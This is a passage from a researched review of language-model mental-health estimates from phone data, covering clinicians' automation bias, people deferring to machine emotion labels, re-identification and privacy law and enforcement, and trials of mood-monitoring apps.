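Xu and colleagues intend clinicians to read LENS's narratives before appointments with people already receiving care for depression or anxiety. They reject using LENS to screen populations or make diagnoses. This limit is reasonable because a clinician about to see a patient can ask them whether the narrative is true. But at three narratives a day, LENS would produce 42 between fortnightly appointments. Someone would have to read them all or summarise them again, and each summary could add errors.

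### Whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning

An explanation can be faithful to the data, which is what the volunteers checked in GPT-4's passages, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might estimate severe anxiety mainly because the person's last score was high, then explain the estimate with two accurate sentences about poor sleep.

Ji and colleagues' design for OAK-Mind should help with the second problem. Its agents work from one another's written accounts, so the text about sleep or mobility is part of how the system reaches its verdict, and a reader can inspect each stage. However, the last agent could still base its verdict mostly on the person's first questionnaire score and write a rationale about behaviour. Ji and colleagues did not test for this.

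Clinicians may use an explanation to decide whether to trust an estimate. If the explanation cites better sleep and the patient confirms it, the clinician may accept the model's verdict of "improved" even if the model based it on something else.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers have measured how wrong advice affects clinicians' decisions, though the advice in these experiments did not come from phone data. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to this subject. In it, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without help and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Four of the 12 recommendations were wrong. Five experienced specialists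 had already rated every drug for every patient as a good (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice.

| Advice | Average score for the choice (0–1) | Confidence in it (1–5) | How helpful the advice seemed (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 | – |
| Correct | 0.384 | 3.65 | 3.52 |
| Wrong | 0.299 | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| Wrong, with patient details as reasons | 0.262 | 3.67 | 3.48 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when the advice was wrong, and their small improvement when it was correct could have been due to chance. Overall, they did no better with the system than without it. Given these average effects, the advice would have to be right about 68% of the time to avoid making choices worse overall. In the earlier general-population example, only 25% of the phone test's flags were right.

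Clinicians were also about equally confident in every condition, even when their choices got worse, and they rated wrong advice almost as helpful as correct advice. People can like a tool that does not help them, which is a reason to be cautious about the enthusiasm of the eight clinicians who tried GPT-4.

Scores were lowest when the wrong advice came with four details from the patient's history as reasons. A phone-based system would offer similar reasons, such as fewer steps and more time at home. The reasons didn't protect clinicians from the error, but the result does not prove that they did harm, because the difference between scores for wrong advice with these reasons (0.262) and without any (0.298) was not statistically significant.

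Jabbour and colleagues found much the same in a study of medical images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

Language models give advice in fluent prose and can discuss almost any case, so doctors might treat them differently. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that giving physicians a language model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did better on its own. The physicians apparently failed to use good advice.

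*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested how incorrect AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. It randomised 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw a version in which researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

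Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Doctors with flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so forced use does not explain the difference.

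Because the trial compared good advice with bad advice and had no group without advice, it can't show whether the doctors would have done better overall without ChatGPT. In the trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to make the doctors catch serious errors reliably.

### How far these results apply to phone data

All these experiments used written cases or images, so clinicians had no patient to question. The results therefore probably exaggerate the danger of using phone data in ordinary care. The clinicians whom Englhardt and colleagues interviewed said they would base diagnoses and treatment on direct contact with patients. A psychiatrist may also give less weight to a phone app's estimate than to a recommendation that appears to draw on medical knowledge.

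Phone estimates are also more dangerous because their errors are often harder to spot. In the antidepressant experiment, the case description contained the fact that should have ruled out the wrong drug. One patient, for example, had heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which made venlafaxine a poor choice, and a clinician who knew the drug could spot the error from the description. A summary of phone data often gives no such clue, as with Mara's ankle.

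Phone estimates are also wrong more often than most doctors would expect of a medical test. A clinician who follows ChatGPT on a textbook case will often benefit. But phone data is so weak that even a clinician who weighed the estimate perfectly would gain little from it, and relying on it too much could still do considerable harm.

How a clinic uses the estimate could change these results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues point out in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that early studies mostly treated the language model as a tool and not as an active collaborator in diagnosis. For phone data, it may matter whether the clinician talks to the patient before opening the summary. A clinician who does so can compare the summary with an independent view, while one who reads "likely improved" first may ask fewer questions about what has got worse.

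### People who are told how they feel

When phone owners read their own estimates, their knowledge of their own feelings is the obvious safeguard against errors. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) argues that users of systems that interpret emotion can compare the system's interpretation with their own experience, whereas most patients cannot check a medical diagnosis.

Experiments suggest that this comparison is less reliable than it sounds. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) measured the electrical activity of 64 people's skin, which changes with sweating and therefore with arousal. One group was told the readings showed how "stressed" they were, a second was told they showed how "alert and engaged" they were, and a third was given no interpretation. The label significantly affected the emotions people reported. Participants described how they had tested the system,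 but still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they thought the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

People can even find meaning in random output. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote about their feelings while a meter that moved at random appeared to show the mood of their writing. Their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Many tested it by watching how it responded to each word, and many made excuses when it didn't match their mood. One participant was satisfied they had shown the meter was wrong, but still said it had met their expectations. With 12 participants, the rating is only a rough indication, but the excuses suggest why an app that estimates depression slightly better than chance could seem convincing to its users.

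Neither study can fully separate changes in how people felt from changes in how they described their feelings, because the only way to find out what they felt was to ask them. If being told "you seem anxious" makes someone more anxious, the app harms her directly. If it only changes how she describes herself, the harm comes later, when she repeats the app's description to her doctor instead of giving her own.

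Either effect would weaken the plan to follow up each flag with a questionnaire. The earlier calculations assumed that the estimate does not influence how people answer the questionnaire. Someone who has just read "signs of depression" may remember more bad days and score higher on the PHQ-9, so the questionnaire would rule out fewer false alarms. Someone who has read "no sign of depression" may score lower. A service could avoid some of this by giving people the questionnaire before showing them the estimate.

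Some evidence also suggests that a discouraging score does not always make people feel worse. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 healthy sleepers an invented sleep score, either good or poor, and told them it reflected how they usually slept. A poor score did not make their minds more active before sleep or change how well they said they slept. This was a pilot study, so it could have missed a small effect, and people with insomnia or depression might react differently.

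Certainty may explain some of the difference. In a small field study of smartwatch users, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that people trusted themselves when they were sure how they felt, but data suggesting they were in a worse state still sometimes worried them. Some felt better after seeing more positive data, but a few felt that it invalidated their negative emotions, which is close to false reassurance.

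People can correct a record of what they did much more easily than they can judge whether the past two weeks amount to depression. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used wearable data, reports that the system recorded one user's runs as swimming and got the durations of another's cycle rides to the office wrong. Both users noticed the errors because they knew what they had done.

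None of these studies gave people an estimate of depression based on weeks of phone data. Such an estimate could affect mood less than these studies found, because a lasting depressive disorder is harder to influence than stress at a given moment. It could still affect behaviour more, because a label such as "moderate depression" sounds like a medical finding and may determine whether someone seeks help.

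### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Developers often answer concerns about errors by promising that a qualified person will review the output. Xu and colleagues, for example, say that experts must review everything LENS produces. Some rules on medical AI also require human review. Whether reviewers catch errors depends on what they see, what they know and how much time they have.

A reviewer who sees only the written summary can judge whether it is plausible, but the LENS experiment with other people's sensor data suggests that wrong summaries can be plausible too. The reviewer needs the original data to check for wrong numbers, and in Englhardt and colleagues' study that data was a table of 448 values. The reviewer also needs to know how much of the data is missing, and has to speak to the patient or know them well to learn about things the data don't record, such as an injury.

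Speaking to the patient is better for identifying false alarms than missed cases, because a reviewer has no reason to question someone who wasn't flagged. If the service reviews only the people it flags, even skilled reviewers won't talk to those it wrongly clears.

Reviewers also need to know how often the estimates are wrong for people like the one they are assessing, and general knowledge of AI is not a substitute for this. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with it made slightly worse choices and were more confident. Jacobs and colleagues had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so no clinician could learn from experience how reliable the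 advice was. Staff at a clinic that replaced its model every few months would be in a similar position.

Giving clinicians enough time is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed incorrect advice. An editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warned that time pressure in ordinary practice would probably make such mistakes more common.

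In the example of 10,000 adults, the phone test flags 3,000 people. Reviewing them at 12.5 minutes each would take 625 hours, and reviewing the 7,000 cleared people would take another 1,458. Each person could complete a PHQ-9 in less time than a review takes, and the PHQ-9 is more accurate than the phone test. A reviewer who speaks to every patient for long enough to catch the phone test's errors is already carrying out a better assessment than the phone test.

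## Privacy: re-identification tests, enforcement cases and surveys

A reviewer has to look at the patient's phone data to check a language model's estimate properly, so more people see where the patient sleeps and whom they call. The data may also pass through several companies before any reviewer sees them.

### What can leak

In the worked example, Mara's phone recorded a raw trace of coordinates, call times and screen unlocks, which together show where she lives and when she is out. The estimated PHQ-9 score of 13 is an inference about her health, which she did not report herself. The written summary combines this inference with part of the trace in a short paragraph.

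Someone who obtains a raw location trace needs a map and some time to interpret it. A screening score takes a second to read, but it does little harm until someone connects it to a person's name. A written summary is the easiest to misuse because anyone can understand it and paste it into an email or a referral letter, where the app's deletion rules don't apply. Masking names doesn't solve this. AWARE Narrator replaces phone numbers with labels such as "person 6", but a housemate who read about a student's calls could probably guess who person 6 was.

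A leak can also spread false information. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the people flagged by the phone test were not depressed, so a leaked list would falsely suggest that they were. Mara could correct the record only by telling everyone who had seen the list about her ankle.

### Where the data go

Suppose Mara's app uses a commercial language model and sends the result to her clinic. Not every app includes all of these stages.

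| Stage | What it handles | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Coordinates, calls, app use, perhaps the text of notifications | Mara and anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Mapping service | Coordinates that the app wants to turn into place names | The mapping company |
| App server | Daily measures or the full trace, account details, estimates | The developer's staff, possibly its hosting company, and any intruder |
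| Tracking tools | Email or device identifiers, pages viewed, answers to questions | Advertising and analytics companies |
| Model provider | The prompt and the model's reply | The provider, within the limits of its contract |
| Clinic record | The score and summary, beside Mara's name and medical history | Clinicians, office staff, Mara, and sometimes her insurer |

Phan and Le (2025) point out in *From Coordinates to Context* that AWARE Narrator sends raw coordinates to Google Maps to look up what is at each location. A mapping company can therefore receive someone's movements before any language model does.

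The model provider doesn't need Mara's name, because the app can send her data under a code and match the reply to her account afterwards. How much this protects her depends on whether someone could identify her from the data alone.

### How few data points identify a person

De Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records covering 1.5 million people. The records gave places only to the nearest phone mast and times only to the nearest hour. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a classic result.

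Someone is singled out when only one trace in the records passes through all four points. To name the person behind that trace, an attacker still has to know where a particular person was on four occasions, but a colleague or former partner often would.

Phan and Le tested a more direct attack using GPS data from 48 students at Dartmouth College. They reduced each day to simple statistics, such as the average and range of the student's latitude and longitude. They trained a model on days labelled with the student's identity, then used it to identify the student behind each remaining day. The table shows how often the model's first guess was right. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

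| Share of days with known owners | GPS statistics | Place categories, routines and class schedules | Place categories and time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 41% | 25% |
| 50% | 69% | 30% | 22% |
| 20% | 57% | 19% | 15% |

The last column is for Phan and Le's proposed protection, which replaces coordinates with broad categories such as "home", "school" and "recreation". It cuts the attacker's success rate by about two-thirds or more, but the attacker still does seven to 12 times better than chance. The test used one day of data at a time, and an attacker who combined a fortnight of data from the same unknown student would probably do better.

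Wearable data can identify people too. In the GLOBEM test described earlier, a simple model matched nearly half of new days to the right record, while guessing would succeed about once in 700 attempts. People's habits are distinctive enough that even daily totals for sleep, steps and time at home can reveal who they are.

### What language models can work out from text

Lermen and colleagues studied whether language models could identify people from what they had written under a pseudonym. They removed direct identifiers and tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they already knew. The system correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

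The team also ran the system on interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The team believes it identified at least nine of them, though it had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain. Each attempt cost a few dollars at most. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is how much less it costs.

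A model can also work out private facts about someone without knowing their name. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) reported that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from ordinary Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

None of these tests used summaries of phone data, but a summary of someone's weekday mornings at a secondary school and Thursday visit to a physiotherapist contains similar clues. Deleting the person's name before sending it to a model provider or a research archive is weak protection.

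### Inference without a health app

People who avoid health apps can still produce data that others could use to estimate their mood. *CareNet* (Nef and Rodrigues, 2025) describes software that looks for signs of depression in the traffic passing through a home router. It uses the times when devices are active and the sites they contact, without reading messages or web pages. It then scores each of the nine symptoms of major depression in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis.

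Late-night activity, for example, counts towards disturbed sleep, and rapid requests to many different sites count towards poor concentration. Food orders count towards the appetite score. In the test, a symptom counted as present if its score reached 0.6 out of 1 on at least six of the previous 14 days. If five symptoms are present, including low mood or loss of interest, the software reports a likely depressive episode.

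Nef and Rodrigues tested the software on existing recordings of network traffic, with no information about anyone's mental health. It marked sleep and concentration problems as present in a 40-day recording, but nobody knows whether the people recorded slept badly. The test also covered only four of the nine symptoms, too few to trigger the five-symptom rule. It showed that someone can calculate depression scores from router data, but it could not check whether those scores are right.

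Screening from router traffic raises privacy problems whether or not it is accurate. A router handles the traffic of every device in the home, including guests' devices, and this traffic can be collected without anyone installing an app or granting a permission. CareNet is meant to keep its data inside the home, but an internet provider can see much of the same traffic, and so can whoever runs the network in an office or student residence. Nef and Rodrigues cite a 2018 study that used campus Wi-Fi records to screen students for depression.

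### Enforcement cases

The best-documented leaks of mental health data came from ordinary advertising tools. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, promised to keep health data private, but the US Federal Trade Commission charged that it gave Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest people's email addresses, IP addresses and information from their health questionnaires. An email address can be enough for an advertising company to find the matching account, and signing up for counselling already suggests something about a person's mental health.

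BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in what the FTC called its first action to return money to people whose health data had been compromised. The order bans the company from sharing health data for advertising. It must also get express consent before disclosing personal data to certain third parties, according to IAPP's *FTC finalizes $7.8M order against BetterHelp over sensitive data sharing* (2023).

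The FTC alleged that Cerebral, an online mental health care provider, shared information about nearly 3.2 million people with companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. The information included names, prescriptions and medical histories. The Markup (2024) reported that one tracker sent Meta people's answers to questions about their mental health symptoms, along with information that could identify them. According to TechTarget, Cerebral had used such trackers since its launch in October 2019 but did not review its data sharing until 2023.

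The complaint also described privacy failures that did not involve advertising companies. Former employees could open patients' records for months after leaving. Patients who logged in at the same time sometimes saw each other's diagnoses and medications. Cerebral also mailed more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, whose wording appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. A language model's estimate of a patient's depression would have been just as exposed if stored in the same systems, even if the model provider had handled it carefully.

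Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, but nearly $5.1 million of that was for refunds over its cancellation practices. It had to pay only $2 million of a $10 million civil penalty because it could not afford the full amount. That is about 63 cents for each person whose data it allegedly shared. A penalty that small may not deter a company that earns more from targeted advertising.

The enforcement case closest to phone behaviour data concerns Gravy Analytics, which sold location records. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company drew virtual boundaries around healthcare facilities and places of worship, then sold lists of people whose phones had been inside them. According to the law firm Hunton, the complaint also covered the sale of inferences from location data, including inferences about medical conditions. Gravy could therefore sell claims about people's health without being their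 doctor, insurer or app provider.

In a separate statement on this and a similar case, FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson objected to the sale of precise, non-anonymised location data without people's informed consent. He noted that anonymised data would still be valuable for advertising and analytics. The re-identification results make this alternative less reassuring, because a trace without a name may still match only one person.

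On 29 July 2026, Utah joined the FTC and California in suing the telehealth company Hims & Hers, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026). The FTC's case page lists five more states as plaintiffs. The FTC alleges that the company shared health information with Meta and Snap through customer lists and website trackers. The company's services include mental health care (Physicians Practice, 2026), but the FTC's announcement doesn't specify that mental health data were involved. The court has not yet decided the case.

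Private lawsuits can cost companies more. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that a federal judge in California will approve a $59.5 million settlement over a period-tracking app that shared sensitive data with Google. That is more than seven times what BetterHelp paid. Richards (2026), in *Have you used the Opal screen time app?*, describes a new class action alleging that the screen-time app Opal sent users' sign-up answers and device data to an analytics firm.

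These cases do not show how often apps leak data, because regulators and lawyers choose which companies to pursue. None concerned a language model's estimate of depression, but a developer that added such estimates to an app with the same trackers would take the same risk with more sensitive data.

### Laws on inferred conditions

Whether HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies depends largely on who holds the data. It covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA protects Mara's estimate as it would a blood test if her clinic supplies the app, but usually not if she downloads the same app herself.

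Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers much of that gap. Its definition of health data expressly includes information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning, so a depression estimate based on steps and screen time counts. A company needs consent to collect more health data than its service requires, separate consent to share it, and signed authorisation to sell it.

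The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal a person's health. To use such data, a company needs explicit consent or another listed justification, such as providing medical care. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection can cover sensitive information that is only inferred from other data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so Mara's incorrect score of 13 would be protected.

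The table shows roughly how the three laws would treat an estimate about someone living in the relevant place.

| Who holds the estimate | HIPAA | Washington's act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic or its contractor | Applies | Exempts data under HIPAA | Applies |
| An app the person chose | Usually doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| An employer, about its staff | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |
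| A public university, about its students | Usually doesn't apply | Exempts government bodies | Applies |
| A parent monitoring the home | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Usually exempts household activity |

In the US, the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices even where no health privacy law applies. The BetterHelp and Cerebral cases relied heavily on promises the companies had broken. A company that makes no promises is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC treated Gravy's sale of sensitive location data as unfair in itself.

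Removing identifiers can also take data outside these laws. One method HIPAA allows is to delete 18 types of identifier, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. Mara's table might qualify, because it numbers the days instead of dating them and contains no coordinates. But in the GLOBEM test, a model could often recognise people from daily measures like hers, so deleting these identifiers may not be enough. The GDPR is stricter and exempts data only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person.

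### What people are willing to share

Surveys suggest that people's comfort with sharing phone data depends on the type of data and who receives it. In a 2019 study, *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives on Sharing Passively Collected Smartphone Data for Mental Health*, Nicholas and colleagues gave a questionnaire to about 200 adults. Participants were more comfortable sharing data about sleep, mood and exercise than about location and communication, and more comfortable sharing with their doctor than with family or an electronic health record. A patient who is willing to share a model's estimate with a doctor may therefore be less willing to have the doctor file it in that record.

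Willingness can also reflect how little people think about the risk. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used language models for support. The participants said little about privacy, and some had told a chatbot things they had not felt comfortable telling a therapist. Others held back identifying details and saw this as their own responsibility. One wanted the model to remember past conversations but wanted to "choose what it keeps".

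Several participants also wanted to share more information. One hoped to connect a Fitbit and counselling notes to the model, and another wanted it to tell a therapist how they were feeling. People who already use chatbots for support are probably more comfortable with sharing than those who avoid them, so these 20 interviews can't show what patients in general would accept.

People can protect their privacy by withholding details only if they know what they are revealing. Someone can leave a suicidal thought out of a message, but cannot easily edit two weeks of sleep and movement data, and may not know what a model will conclude from them. Agreeing to share step counts does not mean agreeing to have a model estimate depression from them. The interviews and the 2019 survey do not show how patients would react to seeing a condition they had never mentioned appear in their records.

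### Parents, universities, employers and insurers

Nef and Rodrigues designed CareNet for adolescents in shared homes and intended caregivers to be among those who see its results. It could help a parent notice a change early, but it also counts visits to crisis services as evidence of suicidal thoughts, and a teenager who knows this might avoid looking for help online. The GDPR lets children consent to online services from an age between 13 and 16, depending on the country, but a parent who controls the router can collect the data without the child's agreement.

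A university can be a student's landlord, internet provider and source of counselling at once. A student might share an estimate of their anxiety or depression with the counselling service but not want it to reach the office that decides on leave of absence. In the US, the education privacy law FERPA usually governs student records, including many held by campus clinics, so students can't assume that HIPAA applies.

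US disability law restricts the medical questions employers can ask their staff, but makes an exception for voluntary wellness programmes. An employer that receives only group results can still learn about individuals. If the number of people at high risk in a team of six falls from two to one the week after a colleague leaves, anyone who sees both reports can guess that the colleague was one of the two.

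American health insurers generally can't charge individual customers more because of past depression, but life and disability insurers usually can ask about mental health and, with the applicant's permission, obtain medical records. An incorrect entry of "moderate depression" in Mara's file could therefore delay her application or raise her premium years later.

### Running the model on the phone

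The most direct technical remedy is to keep the data on the phone and run the model there. Kirovska and Pejović (2025), in *The Reports of My Capabilities Are Greatly Exaggerated*, tested whether a small language model could do the screening. They used GPT-4o mini as a stand-in for models that fit on a phone, but ran it on OpenAI's servers, so the study measured accuracy and not how well a phone would run such a model.

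The model received two weeks of a student's phone data and predicted whether the student scored 3 or more on the PHQ-4. Each of the eight prompts included ten solved examples. The table shows the range of accuracy across the prompts.

| Records | GPT-4o mini | Random forest | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Experience, Android | 44–60% | 76% | 68% |
| College Experience, iPhone | 54–60% | 59% | 61% |
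| GLOBEM | 52–54% | 78% | 51% |

With the worst prompt on the Android data, 33% of the samples the model flagged came from students with high scores, compared with about 32% of all samples, so a flag was almost useless for identifying those students. Kirovska and Pejović conclude that the task is beyond current small models, but that is too general a conclusion to draw from one model that had not been trained for the task. Fan and colleagues' trained Qwen3-4B roughly matched the best conventional methods, and it has half as many parameters as the largest models that Kirovska and Pejović say developers have run on phones.

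A random forest needs far less computing power than either and did much better on two of the three sets of records. Its scores may be too high if the same students appeared on both sides of the 70–30 split of the records, which the paper doesn't specify. Even so, developers can get an estimate about as good as current methods allow without sending data to a large language model.

When data is processed on the phone, it doesn't pass through the app server or the model provider. This doesn't protect against a controlling partner who knows the passcode, and a cloud backup may copy the data elsewhere. Once Mara sends the estimate to her clinic, it is as exposed there as any other medical record.

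### Federated training and added noise

Developers still need data from many people to train a model. In federated training, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A server combines the changes and returns an improved model. Phan and Le warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct private data from those changes, and that a malicious participant can corrupt the model. The method also protects only the training data and doesn't limit who sees the finished model's estimates.

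Adding random noise can limit what anyone learns from the training. The usual standard, differential privacy, compares the results of a calculation *M* on two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's records. For every set of possible results *S*, it requires:

P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

If *ε* is 0.1, including Mara's records can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without them. The guarantee weakens with each further calculation on her records. After 14 daily calculations, each with an *ε* of 0.1, the limit rises to about 4.1 under the simplest accounting, which adds the *ε* values together.

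Adding noise suits published statistics and model training better than screening. Differential privacy uses noise to ensure that one person's data barely affects the result, but a screening result should depend on that person's data. Adding noise directly to Mara's coordinates would protect her only by making the measures less accurate. Errors of several hundred metres could hide a long stay in one place or show a journey she never made.

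### Coarser location

Making location data less precise only modestly reduces the risk of re-identification. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of people they could single out fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduced that share by about a fifth.

Phan and Le's broad categories work better because they discard the position. Their software looks up each coordinate on a map stored on the researchers' own server. The map data for the areas around Dartmouth and Beijing took up less than 3 GB combined. A language model sorted the 103 types of place into categories. For example, it counted a dormitory as "home". The model was given only the names of the types, never anyone's movements, and its categories matched the researchers' labels 91% of the time.

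Removing the more identifying measures barely reduced accuracy. Predictions of stress for students outside the training data were right 62% of the time with or without them. But accuracy varied by about 14 percentage points from student to student, so the study could have missed a modest loss. The model was also weak, so it had little accuracy to lose. The study did not test predictions of depression or anxiety.

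The place categories also have to stay broad. Phan and Le report that, in a separate set of GPS records, detailed place types identified people more than 96% of the time. Detailed types can also reveal more at a glance than coordinates do, because an entry such as "psychiatric clinic, 50 minutes" can be understood without a map. Phan and Le suggest that other researchers could change the prompt to pick out medical facilities, which would restore some of the sensitive information that the broad categories remove.

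### Short retention

Deleting data early limits what an intruder, employee or court can later obtain. The FTC's orders require BetterHelp and Cerebral to adopt retention schedules, and Cerebral must delete most data it doesn't need for care, payment or running its services unless people agree to let it keep the data. Deleting the original data doesn't erase what a tracker has already sent to an advertiser or what a doctor has copied into a letter. Clinics also have to keep medical records for years.

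Monitoring also conflicts with deleting data early, because it needs older data for comparison. Ji and colleagues' system compares two-week periods at least 50 days apart, so an app that deleted everything after a month could not run it. The app could instead delete coordinates each night and keep only daily totals, such as hours at home. Those totals are less revealing, though a model may still recognise the person from them.

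An app that uses phone data only to decide when to offer a questionnaire, as Aalbers and colleagues suggest, does not have to store an estimate. The calculation would run on the phone, and Mara would choose whether to send her PHQ-9 answers to anyone. The notification would still need careful wording, because a colleague who saw "Your recent behaviour suggests depression" on her lock screen would learn the inference without access to her data.

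## Trials, screening programmes and products in use

Even an accurate and private estimate is useful only if someone acts on it and people become healthier as a result. No published trial appears to have used a language model to screen people for depression or anxiety from phone behaviour data, then compared their health with that of people who were not screened. The nearest evidence comes from trials that gave phone data to nurses and patients, and from trials of ordinary questionnaires.

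### Nurses who monitored patients' phones

The main series of trials comes from Denmark. Patients used an app called MONARCA, or a later version called Monsenso, to rate their mood, sleep and stress every day. Monsenso also recorded steps, location and phone use. Patients could see graphs of their own ratings, and a nurse reviewed the data and contacted anyone who seemed to be getting worse.

*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions in Depression* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight randomised trials of mood monitoring, including four of these.

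| Patients | Number | Length | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 67 | 6 months | Normal phone use | No improvement in symptoms |
| Bipolar disorder | 129 | 9 months | Normal phone use | No improvement in symptoms |
| Bipolar disorder, after a hospital stay | 98 | 6 months | Usual care | No effect on readmission |
| Depression, after a hospital stay | 120 | 6 months | Usual care | No effect on readmission or symptoms |

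In the first two trials, depressive symptoms were slightly worse with monitoring, though chance could explain the difference. In the third, 53% of the comparison group dropped out, against 22% of the monitored group, so comparisons of the two groups' symptoms are hard to trust. Monitored patients in the depression trial scored higher on a scale of personal recovery, but this was one of many secondary measures. Three of these patients found the monitoring stressful.

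The review also found a borderline benefit for depression at 12 months. That result came from two other trials, which used automated phone calls and a website and collected no passive data.

In some ways, the Danish trials gave phone data a better chance of helping patients than a screening app would. The nurses also had the patients' own daily ratings, which predict symptoms better than phone behaviour does, and they could phone a patient to ask what had happened. But these patients already had specialist care, and the bipolar trials excluded anyone in a current major episode, so there was less room for improvement. Monitoring could still help people who get no care, but these trials can't show whether it does.

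They also can't separate the effect of the data from that of a nurse's phone call. A later Danish trial could separate the two. According to its 2023 protocol, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, all patients monitor themselves, but only one group has a clinician who responds to the data. One of the two comparison groups gets the same therapy exercises as that group, so the main difference between them is the clinician's response.

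### Smaller studies with better results

Several smaller studies had more encouraging results but weaker designs. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, a 2025 review, found only one study that gave feedback to participants. In it, Cho and colleagues used an app to send patients with mood disorders warnings such as "Recently, your life rhythm is irregular." Patients then walked more and got more light during the day. Over a year, they had fewer recurrences and shorter mood episodes than patients without the app. But Cho and colleagues did not assign patients to groups at random, so the app users may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with.

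An early programme called Mobilyze! used phone sensors to support treatment for depression. *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders* reports that participants' PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 0.82 points a week. The programme had no control group, and participants in the Digital Mental Health Study improved without treatment.

Jason Nan and Jyoti Mishra report in *Treating the Person, Not the Population* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) that their PerMA trial "nearly doubled standard remission rates". They used wearables and machine learning to identify what affected each person's mood, then gave that person a lifestyle plan. A comparison with "standard" rates is weaker than one with a randomised control group, because people willing to wear a device and follow a plan may be more likely to recover anyway. Because PerMA tested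 a treatment, even a large benefit wouldn't show that screening works.

The behavioural activation pilot came closest to using a language model and phone data together in care, but the model was given only what the adolescents wrote. BBRF's *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents* (2025) reports 38 participants, of whom only 13 supplied passive phone data. The researchers found that activity and symptoms were related within individuals over time but not between individuals, which suits monitoring better than screening. They did not test whether giving therapists this information improved treatment.

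### Telling people that they may be depressed

An app that screens the public would usually show people a result and advise some of them to seek help, without a nurse involved. The German DISCOVER trial tested this approach with an online PHQ-9. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* reports that 4,878 people completed the screening, of whom 1,178 scored 10 or more and had not been diagnosed or treated in the past year.

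The researchers randomly assigned these 1,178 people to one of three groups. The first got no result. The second got a standard message saying that they had significant depressive symptoms, with advice to see a professional, a link for booking an appointment and information about treatment. The third got a version of this message that mentioned their own symptoms and circumstances.

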